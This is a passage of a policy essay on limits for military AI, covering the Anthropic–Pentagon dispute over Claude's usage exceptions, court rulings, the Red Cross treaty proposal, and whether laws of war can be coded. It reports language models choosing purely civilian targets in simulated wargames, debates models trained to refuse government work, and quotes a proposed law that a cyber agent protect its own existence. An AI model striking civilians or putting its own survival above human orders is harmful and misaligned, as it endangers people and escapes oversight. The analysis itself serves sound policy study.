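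Section 3 requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to order the termination of contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need or testing, and must report each exception to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Other provisions call for models from several suppliers, which would reduce each supplier's bargaining power.

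Section 2 of the memorandum doesn't expressly prohibit usage policies. A strict reader could say that it doesn't cover a policy the company can't enforce, because such a policy doesn't give the company the capability to prevent anything. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* nonetheless interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets it similarly and says that most people consider the provision a response to the Anthropic dispute. A model trained to refuse certain tasks is harder to classify, because its maker can't switch it off during a battle but has already prevented some uses of it.

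### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

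Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasons publicly two days after meeting Hegseth. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the department makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that the guardrails the weapons needed did not exist. He did not object to the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine.

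A fairly accurate system may still be too unreliable. Suppose a drone's software classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly, and the drone searches a district with 10 rocket launchers and 2,000 civilian lorries. The software will probably recognise all 10 launchers, but it will also mistake about 20 lorries for launchers, so about two thirds of the vehicles it identifies as launchers will be civilian. An officer who checks each target can catch many of these mistakes, but a fully autonomous weapon attacks without that check.

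This resembles a helicopter maker's limit on how much its aircraft can lift. The maker knows how the machine fails and can state the limit without deciding where the pilot flies. Amodei reasoned similarly in an email to the Pentagon on 15 January, saying that the proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. But a helicopter maker publishes the maximum weight, whereas Amodei's statement gives neither Claude's error rate nor an acceptable one, so an outsider can't tell how far short the model fell or when the exception should end. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His claim was also about the models of February 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

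His objection to surveillance, by contrast, would get stronger as software improves. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. This is also an argument against using the law as the only limit, because the law may not have caught up with what AI can do.

The Pentagon's main answer was that private companies must not stop it from using what it buys for any lawful purpose. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It could have added that its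 own testers are the right people to judge reliability, but that argument is weaker because the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

If the Pentagon really had no such plans, the two exceptions would have restricted almost nothing it did in 2026 and protected almost nobody. A limit of this kind matters when a later official wants to do what it forbids, and both sides cared about that possibility.

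The exceptions were also weak because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon was using its model, so it would have depended on the Pentagon's honesty. If an official had broken the terms on a classified network, the company might never have found out.

### Two courts, two answers

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that may endanger military systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which might let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*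 (2026) quotes the company as saying that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth made it formal on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

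In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to Claude after deployment. It conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the law they had used.

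The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law and reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered authorised by its contract. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

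The majority relied on thin evidence. Part of it was that Claude had refused some questions from government researchers. In Lin's account of what appears to be the same incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. Steptoe reports that the evidence also included Anthropic saying a potential operation would violate its terms. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation, unless the remark was about the terms in general. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

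Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to limit a government. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, so under her ruling it can drop a company that insists on conditions but can't punish it for arguing about them in public. The Washington ruling matters more for rules built into machines. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to train refusals into the model, which could stop an operation, as the contractual exceptions could not. A component such as Arkin's governor would probably be safe if the Pentagon had ordered it and controlled it, but a manufacturer that added one on its own initiative would be taking a risk, even if it had good reasons.

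Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the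 department, but other federal agencies may still use it.

### How other laboratories changed their policies

Other laboratories had relaxed their limits before Anthropic's dispute began. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced that ban with a narrower one on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

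All three changes went in the same direction, and none required consent from anyone outside the company. Anthropic's policy had also moved that way, since its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers even before the negotiations. According to the White House fact sheet, in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. With eight other suppliers, the department could do without one that insisted on conditions.

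The people who build a company's models may also disagree with its policy. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic. If enough engineers refused to work on unrestricted military models, the Pentagon would have trouble replacing them all, but the Google employees who won the promise in 2018 could not hold the company to it for even seven years.

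A government can't rewrite a supplier's limit by itself, but the supplier can, and a government with other suppliers can buy from them instead. Such a limit may still be useful for a short time, while a technology is new and only one or two companies understand how it fails.

### The Red Cross proposal

A treaty would apply to every supplier in the countries that joined it. The ICRC published its proposal in May 2021, with two prohibitions and a set of restrictions. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For the rest, it recommended limits such as these:

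- attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- restrict how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale;
- use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- keep a person supervising it who can intervene in time and switch it off.

The table compares the proposal with the other limits for four weapons, on the far-fetched assumption that each one runs on Claude.

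| Weapon | Law of armed conflict alone | Anthropic's exception | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised interceptor that shoots down rockets | Lawful | Arguable, since a person supervises it but doesn't choose targets | Allowed within the limits |
| Drone that hunts two types of launcher | Lawful if its users take feasible precautions | Prohibited | Allowed over empty ground, but not near the farm |
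| Sentry gun that fires at anything moving | Unlawful where civilians may enter the area | Prohibited | Prohibited everywhere |
| Drone that keeps learning in flight, so that nobody can predict its targets | Probably unlawful | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Article 51 already requires commanders to direct attacks at military objectives, which they can hardly do with a drone whose targets they can't predict. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons would mainly make this limit explicit in a treaty and give reviewers a clearer reason to reject such weapons.

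The prohibition on targeting people would change much more. A launcher is a military object whatever its crew intends, but a person's status can change in seconds. Soldiers who are trying to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets, and civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Sensors are poor at telling these people apart, which is a good reason for a prohibition today but would be a weaker one if sensors got much better. Supporters also argue from human dignity, an objection that would apply even if sensors were perfect.

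### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the argument prominent in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Killing a person can be justified only if somebody has considered that person's life and found sufficient reason to take it.
2. A machine can sort people into categories but can't understand what a life is worth.
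3. If a machine selects the person, then nobody has considered that person's life.
4. So the killing wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

The ICRC took a similar view in its 2018 paper on ethics. It held that how a person dies matters as well as whether they die, including how somebody decided to kill them.

Critics of the first step point out that an artillery crew that shells a trench never considers the men in it one by one, yet few people think this violates the soldiers' dignity. They add that human attention can be worse than none, since some soldiers kill out of hatred. Critics of the third step say that the commander who launches the weapon makes the decision and the machine only carries it out. A further objection is that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, banning them for the sake of dignity would mean that more civilians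 die so that a person can make the decision.

Supporters can reasonably reply that an artillery crew fires at a particular trench at a particular time because somebody has decided that the soldiers there are worth attacking, while a sentry gun may fire weeks after its commander switched it on, at a person nobody knew would come. But this difference depends on how specific the order is. A commander who sends a drone to attack armed men in one trench in the next five minutes has decided about as much as the artillery crew. The argument from dignity is therefore stronger against weapons that wait or roam than against weapons that target people in general.

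Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, partly because people mean such different things by it. The survey by Rosendorf and colleagues supports her advice, since worries about mistakes mattered more to respondents than dignity. This doesn't refute the dignity argument, because a moral claim doesn't depend on its popularity, but it makes dignity a difficult basis for a treaty that needs the consent of governments with different moral traditions.

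### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups blamed years of stalemate largely on states that had abused this rule.

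On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of government experts adopted a final report containing "elements for an instrument", which could become the basis for negotiations. The elements grew out of a draft that the group's chair had revised repeatedly since 2024. The 2024 and 2025 versions had two tiers. The first would have prohibited weapons that nobody can use without breaking the law of armed conflict. The second would have required context-appropriate human judgement and control over other autonomous weapons, through measures such as limits on targets, area and duration, legal reviews, and training for operators. These versions did not include the general prohibition on targeting people that the ICRC wants, so they were closer to a restatement of existing duties. Experts negotiated the wording until the end, so individual provisions may differ in the final report.

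The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. Russia says that existing law already applies to these weapons and is sufficient, and that new restrictions would be premature. It has also argued that autonomous systems could make fewer errors than human operators. American officials argued in a 2018 paper that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, and in 2021 they proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. In late 2025 both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on the weapons.

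Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already applies, and supporters don't deny it, but the two sides disagree about who should interpret it. Each government now decides for itself how much human judgement is enough and what verification is feasible. A treaty could set some common answers, which would benefit people who distrust governments but take some discretion away from governments that trust their own judgement. The claim that machines will make fewer errors is still a forecast.

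The convention's five-yearly Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, the Turkish news channel Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The two-year mandate also means that the UN secretary-general's end-of-2026 deadline for concluding a treaty will be missed. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.

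The mandate required consensus, so the United States and Russia must at least have chosen not to block it. Their acceptance is probably weak evidence of whether they would join a binding protocol, since the mandate commits no state to one. The 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it wouldn't bind some of the armies most likely to field the weapons.

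### When circumstances change

A government that fixes a limit in peacetime can guard against its own poor judgement later. Leaders who have just lost a city are more likely to underrate the harm to people on the other side, and an adviser has a better chance of restraining them by citing a treaty than by citing only an earlier national policy. A treaty also makes restraint less risky. An army may want an autonomous weapon mainly because its enemy might build one, and if both give it up, neither is put at a disadvantage.

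That bargain depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can make a remotely controlled drone fully autonomous. Breaking a rule about how long weapons may operate or what they may target would leave some evidence on the battlefield. Outsiders would have almost no evidence of how much judgement a person exercised unless armies kept records and shared them.

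The main drawback is that a mistaken limit also becomes hard to correct. Suppose that in 2035 a sentry robot proved better than soldiers at recognising people who are surrendering, as Arkin hopes. A treaty that prohibited targeting people would then lead to avoidable deaths every year until its members amended it. After more than a decade of talks, the Geneva experts have two years just to develop a text. A treaty containing a number such as 0.95 would become outdated even faster, because nobody knows what that number will mean for the next generation of sensors.

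Governments can leave treaties, as several European states did with the landmine treaty. But leaving the CCW takes a year's notice, and a state that is at war when the year ends stays bound until the war is over. A protocol on autonomous weapons added to the convention could therefore delay a state's exit until a war ends. That is an advantage over a contract, which Hegseth could threaten to end within three days, and over a directive, which a department can amend at any time.

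The reason for a limit should determine how firmly it is fixed. If the objection is that machines make too many mistakes, the limit ought to come with a test for lifting it. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed that the exception for autonomous weapons would end once independent testers had measured an error rate below a stated figure, though they would still have had to settle on the figure. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on error rates, so for those who accept it, better sensors would be no reason to reopen a prohibition based on it. Treaty drafters could also make a limit easier to tighten than to loosen, much as Arkin's adaptor can switch weapons off by itself but needs a person to switch them back on.

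## Can the law be stated precisely enough for a machine?

Whoever sets the limits on a military machine, an engineer still has to turn them into conditions that software can check. How hard this is depends on what the software has to know. The rules on attacks can be sorted into three types:

| Type of rule | Example | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Don't attack a hospital on the no-strike list | The aim point, the weapon's blast radius and an up-to-date list |
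| Classification | Don't attack a soldier who is surrendering | Sensors and software that can recognise surrender |
| Weighing | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | A forecast of the harm, a value for the military advantage and a rate of exchange between them |

A single attack can involve all of them. Before the imaginary drone fires at a launcher in a farmyard, its software has to check the farm against a list, identify the launcher and weigh the danger to the family in the house.

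### Fixed lists

A no-strike list holds the coordinates of places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Software can compare each aim point with the list and refuse to fire if a listed site lies within the blast radius, a geometric check that requires no judgement. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) explains that constraints suit hard prohibitions like this one because, if the software satisfies the constraint, it is mathematically certain that the machine will never enter the forbidden state. But this certainty applies only to the world as the software represents it, so if a hospital has moved and the list still gives its old address, the software may allow a strike on the new site.

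The tests described earlier support the idea that such rules can be coded. The Naval Postgraduate School's undersea vehicles kept out of forbidden areas, and Arkin's simulated drone held its fire at the cemetery.

People sometimes fail at this simple check. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces there, said the following month that the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match, which a few lines of code could have found.

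A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. A programmer can leave this exception out, because a machine rule may be stricter than the law. Armies can therefore code lists of protected locations today, and most of the remaining work is keeping the lists complete and current. Protected emblems are harder to code because, although the list of them is fixed, a camera still has to recognise a faded red cross on a roof.

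### Classification

The law on who counts as out of the fight is surprisingly easy to write as a formula. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, nobody may attack a person who meets this condition:

$$(C \lor S \lor I) \land \lnot X \land \lnot E$$

*C* means that the person is in the enemy's power, *S* that they clearly express an intention to surrender, and *I* that wounds or sickness have left them unable to defend themselves. *X* is any hostile act and *E* an attempt to escape. A programmer could code the formula quickly, but would also need software that can tell whether *S* is true. A man with raised arms may be surrendering or waving to a friend, and a soldier lying still may be unconscious or aiming.

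Better cameras help only if combatants visibly differ from civilians. Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that in modern wars enemy combatants are generally mixed in with civilians and hard to distinguish from them. A fighter in ordinary clothes looks like a farmer until he picks up a weapon, and even a weapon doesn't prove he is a fighter, because a farmer may own a rifle too.

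Military vehicles are easier to recognize because they have distinctive shapes, but recognition can still fail when conditions change. In December 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental American program for finding missiles. Its developers trained it on data from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said the program was accurate about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was about 90 percent, and he blamed the training data. These round figures come from public remarks about one program, and newer systems may do much better, but the case shows that a system's confidence can be far higher than its accuracy.

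On Simpson's figures, an army that trusted the score would expect about 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications and get about 75. Even a correct rule fails when its input is wrong. Suppose the imaginary drone sees a civilian lorry from an unfamiliar angle, and its software labels the lorry a launcher with a confidence of 0.96. The rule allows an attack at 0.95 or above, so the drone fires and kills the family inside, even though the lawyers wrote a good rule and the programmers coded it properly. An ethical governor wouldn't help, because it would receive the same false label. A proof that the software meets its specification wouldn't help either, because the software did what the specification required.

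Raising the threshold to 0.99 would help only if wrong identifications tended to get lower scores than right ones. Engineers can test this by checking whether about 95 percent of the objects with a score of 0.95 are launchers. They have to repeat the check for new sensors, seasons and landscapes, because a score that is accurate in a desert in summer may be wrong in snow.

People also act on wrong information. According to *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2025), the US military has acknowledged that wrong or missing information led to several attacks in which civilians may have died. One difference is that a hundred drones running the same program will probably all make the same mistake, whereas two officers looking at the same lorry may disagree, which gives them a reason to look again.

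Programmers can therefore code classification today for distinctive military objects, in conditions close to those of the training data. The evidence that software can classify people is much weaker. Diller and colleagues' quadcopter distinguished civilians from enemies well, but only in a simulation where nobody was wounded, frightened or pretending. When a classification remains uncertain, the doubt rule determines how the software must treat the person or object.

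### Proportionality as a threshold

For weighing, even perfect sensors are not enough. Let *H* be the expected civilian harm, *A* the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and *k* the most harm that each unit of advantage can justify. A strike then passes the proportionality test if

$$H \le k \times A$$

In the first section's example, an enemy radar is next to a block of flats. Planners estimate a 50 percent chance that nobody dies, a 30 percent chance of 10 deaths and a 20 percent chance of 25. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 8 deaths. They give the radar 4 points on an invented scale of military advantage.

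| Threshold *k* (deaths per point) | Most expected deaths allowed | Strike with 8 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Unlawful |
| 1.5 | 6 | Unlawful |
| 2.5 | 10 | Lawful |
| 4 | 16 | Lawful |

The radar, the flats and the weapon are the same in each row, so the strike changes from unlawful to lawful only because somebody chose a different *k*. The law sets no value for *k* and has no unit for military advantage. If the planners had given the radar 3 points, the strike would have been unlawful at a threshold of 2.5 as well. The formula also assumes that twice the advantage justifies twice the harm, though no treaty contains that rule, and it treats a one-in-five chance of 25 deaths as no worse than five certain deaths.

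Nallur concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportional. That is right if the governor has to find *k* and *A* itself. If people supply both numbers, the comparison is trivial, and Arkin's prototype already made a similar one using a table of limits its designers had invented.

Armies have used numbers of this kind to decide who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes two American thresholds that a legal scholar reconstructed from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported threshold for urban strikes was 35. Killing five civilians to destroy an empty lorry would have been excessive, even though the number of deaths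 was well below both thresholds.

### Asking experts for a number

Even if the law contains no number, legal experts might agree on one. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, tested this on 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

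All participants read about a war in which one country had invaded another without justification. The defending army had a brief chance to attack two targets near crowded neighbourhoods, the enemy's main headquarters and a fairly small air base, one of three. The text said there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted a target as legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could allow the attack only if it put no civilians at risk, allow it almost regardless of the harm to civilians, name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

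Participants largely agreed about the targets themselves. The headquarters was a legitimate target for 97 percent of the officers and 91 percent of the academics. The agreement ended when they had to name a number:

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths | 50 to 500 | 50 deaths | 15 to 100 |
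| Officers | 50 deaths | 30 to 200 | 50 deaths | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 deaths | 10 to 100 | 40 deaths | 12 to 100 |

At least half of the officers who gave a number would have forbidden an attack on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians, and at least a quarter would have allowed it. Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters, so the figures leave out many who may have found the question unanswerable.

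The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as proportionality requires. The public's answers showed no clear difference between the targets. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that experts respond to relevant facts.

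Nationality affected the answers more than profession did. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned a range of 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. Academics' specialities and officers' combat experience made no real difference.

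Statman and colleagues considered a group reasonably consistent if the span of the middle half of its answers was no larger than the median. No national group of experts met this standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a span-to-median ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43. Irrelevant details also influenced some people. Academics and members of the public gave different answers if the text had mentioned 30 deaths, and the order of the targets affected academics, but officers showed neither effect.

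*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, concluded that the results cast doubt on how reliably the principle protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it. The experiment was harder than a real decision in one respect, because participants had no staff or intelligence reports to consult. It also measured only the product *k* × *A*, not the two factors separately. A person who accepted 500 deaths may have valued civilian lives less than one who accepted 50, or may have thought that destroying the headquarters would end the war. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replied to the study, named differing estimates of the advantage, the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions as causes of the disagreement.

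### Whether disagreement rules out a coded standard

One response is that a programmer can't code a standard that experts can't apply consistently. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, on the missing coefficient: "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

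Amichai Cohen, another law professor who replied to the study, thinks the search for a number misses the purpose of the rule. He argues that the drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague, and that the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He says international courts have never convicted anyone just for causing too much civilian harm. If he is right, software should check whether the staff took these steps, much of which is a list of yes-or-no questions. But the steps can't replace the final comparison, because a commander who took every one could still approve a strike that killed 500 people for a small gain.

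The opposite response is that disagreement is a good reason to set one public standard. At present, whether a strike that would kill 100 civilians goes ahead may depend on which officer is on duty. A published limit on civilian deaths would apply equally to people near different targets, and outsiders could argue for lowering it. Legislators already set speed limits this way. Nobody can derive 50 kilometres an hour from the idea of careful driving, but a somewhat arbitrary limit is better than letting each driver choose.

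Unlike a speed limit, a limit on civilian deaths could give an enemy a way to prevent an attack. If it knew that the limit for a headquarters was 50, it could move 51 civilians in next door. Officers might also treat the limit as an allowance, although Article 57 would still require them to reduce the harm. The number itself would be politically contentious, since the academics' median for the headquarters was two and a half times the officers'.

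Kremnitzer suggests expressing the military advantage, where possible, in lives saved. Both sides of the formula would then have the same unit, and *k* would be the number of enemy civilians an army may kill to save one life. This rule would be clear, but few governments would want to publish their value of *k*. Planners would also have to guess how many lives destroying one enemy radar would save.

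Coding only the clear cases looks more promising. Statman and colleagues found that experts can still recognise plainly excessive attacks, so software could block those and leave the uncertain cases to a person. A weapon with no person to consult could be programmed to fire only when expected civilian harm is zero. The Red Cross proposal to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present has this effect. When *H* is zero, the strike passes for any positive *k*, so the machine doesn't have to weigh anything. It must still establish that no civilians are in the area, which is a classification problem.

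### Tests of language models

A language model can read the treaty itself, so its users might hope to apply the law without first turning it into a formula. Recent tests give some idea of how well this works.

Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 play the governments of warring countries in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions. He classified the available strikes in advance as military, dual-use or civilian, and assigned expected deaths to the dual-use and civilian ones. All three models chose some purely civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on such targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Across the models, average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

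The civilian strikes are the more worrying result. Drinkall doesn't claim to know the correct strategy in each crisis, but a deliberate attack on a civilian object is unlawful whatever the strategy, so there was nothing to weigh. All three models are several generations old, and he tested them as sold, without adapting them for military use. The differences between them are probably more informative than the exact rates, because an army's choice of supplier can also change how much risk civilians face.

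*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, with the names removed. The legal problems included human shields, heritage sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario, and the compliance score was the share of legal problems for which a model recommended a lawful action. The best commercial models mostly complied, but small models designed to run on limited hardware recommended unlawful actions in up to about 70 percent of cases. Compressing the models and withholding information made performance much worse. Violations fell when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

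A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a large model in a data centre, so it may have to carry one of the small, compressed models that did badly. An interceptor also doesn't have time for a model to reason at length.

The scores also depend on who set the answers. Two lawyers are probably enough to settle whether a model may bomb a museum. On proportionality, the Israeli study of officers and academics suggests that a different pair might have answered differently, so a high score would show only that the model's answers matched those of the two lawyers. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for European AI regulation, handles this better by comparing models with the median of several experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but 7 of 120 excerpts, although some models were more lenient than the experts. Even if a model could match a median this closely on proportionality,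 someone would still have to choose whose median to use, since different groups gave medians of 125 and 50 for the same headquarters.

A language model that does well in one field of law may not do well in another. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports overall scores of only 0.339 to 0.577 on human rights law, using scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers. Scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774, so a model may nearly always fail at one task even if its average is much higher.

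### Results that would settle the question

An audit would be the deciding test for rules that rely on fixed lists. Inspectors could choose districts at random, find every hospital and school on the ground, and count how many were missing from the list or recorded in the wrong place. If the number was close to zero and stayed there during a war, there would be little reason to doubt that a machine can apply this kind of rule.

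Classification needs a blind field test in conditions the developers haven't seen, with soldiers judging the same sensor data for comparison. The test should include people who surrender, people who are wounded and people who only look armed. It would have to be large, because a machine that makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that it wrongly attacks fewer than one surrendering soldier in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 staged surrenders without an error.

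Software tests cannot settle whether the rule on weighing can be stated precisely enough for a machine while experts disagree about the right answers. A better experiment would repeat the Israeli study but tell participants exactly what the strike would achieve, such as saving 200 lives. If their answers then converged, most of the disagreement was about military advantage, and researchers could test how well machines forecast it. If the answers stayed as far apart as before, the experts disagree about *k* itself, and governments would have to choose a value for it or leave the decision to people.

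## Do AI cyber systems need different rules?

The imaginary drone's rules start from an agreed idea of what an attack is. For software that shuts down a computer without damaging it, states disagree even about that. Michael Hanna approached the problem through fiction, by adapting the laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. In the essay that AFCEA published, he sketched five laws for an autonomous cyber agent that defends a network:

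1. It must take all actions to prevent injury to a human being, and must not let one come to harm through inaction.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect all critical services, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.
4. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first three.
5. It may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm through inaction.

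### One life against a critical service

Hanna asks what such an agent should do when it must weigh a single life against a critical service. Suppose it defends the control network of a regional electricity company. Malware is about to reach the controls of the main transformers, and the agent can stop it only by shutting down a substation. The shutdown would cut power to a man at home whose ventilator has no battery. If the agent does nothing, the region loses electricity for three weeks.

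If the blackout would hurt nobody, the answer under the laws is clear. The first law outranks the third, so the agent keeps the substation running and lets the region lose power. An order to shut the substation down would not change this, because the first law also outranks the second.

But a three-week blackout would almost certainly hurt somebody. Say 1,000 other patients depend on electrical equipment and each has a 0.5 percent chance of dying, which makes five expected deaths. Shutting down the substation would then break the first law by harming one man, and leaving it on would break it by letting about five people die. The first law has no provision for numbers or probabilities, so it can't settle which to do. Orders don't help, since an order to do either would conflict with the first law.

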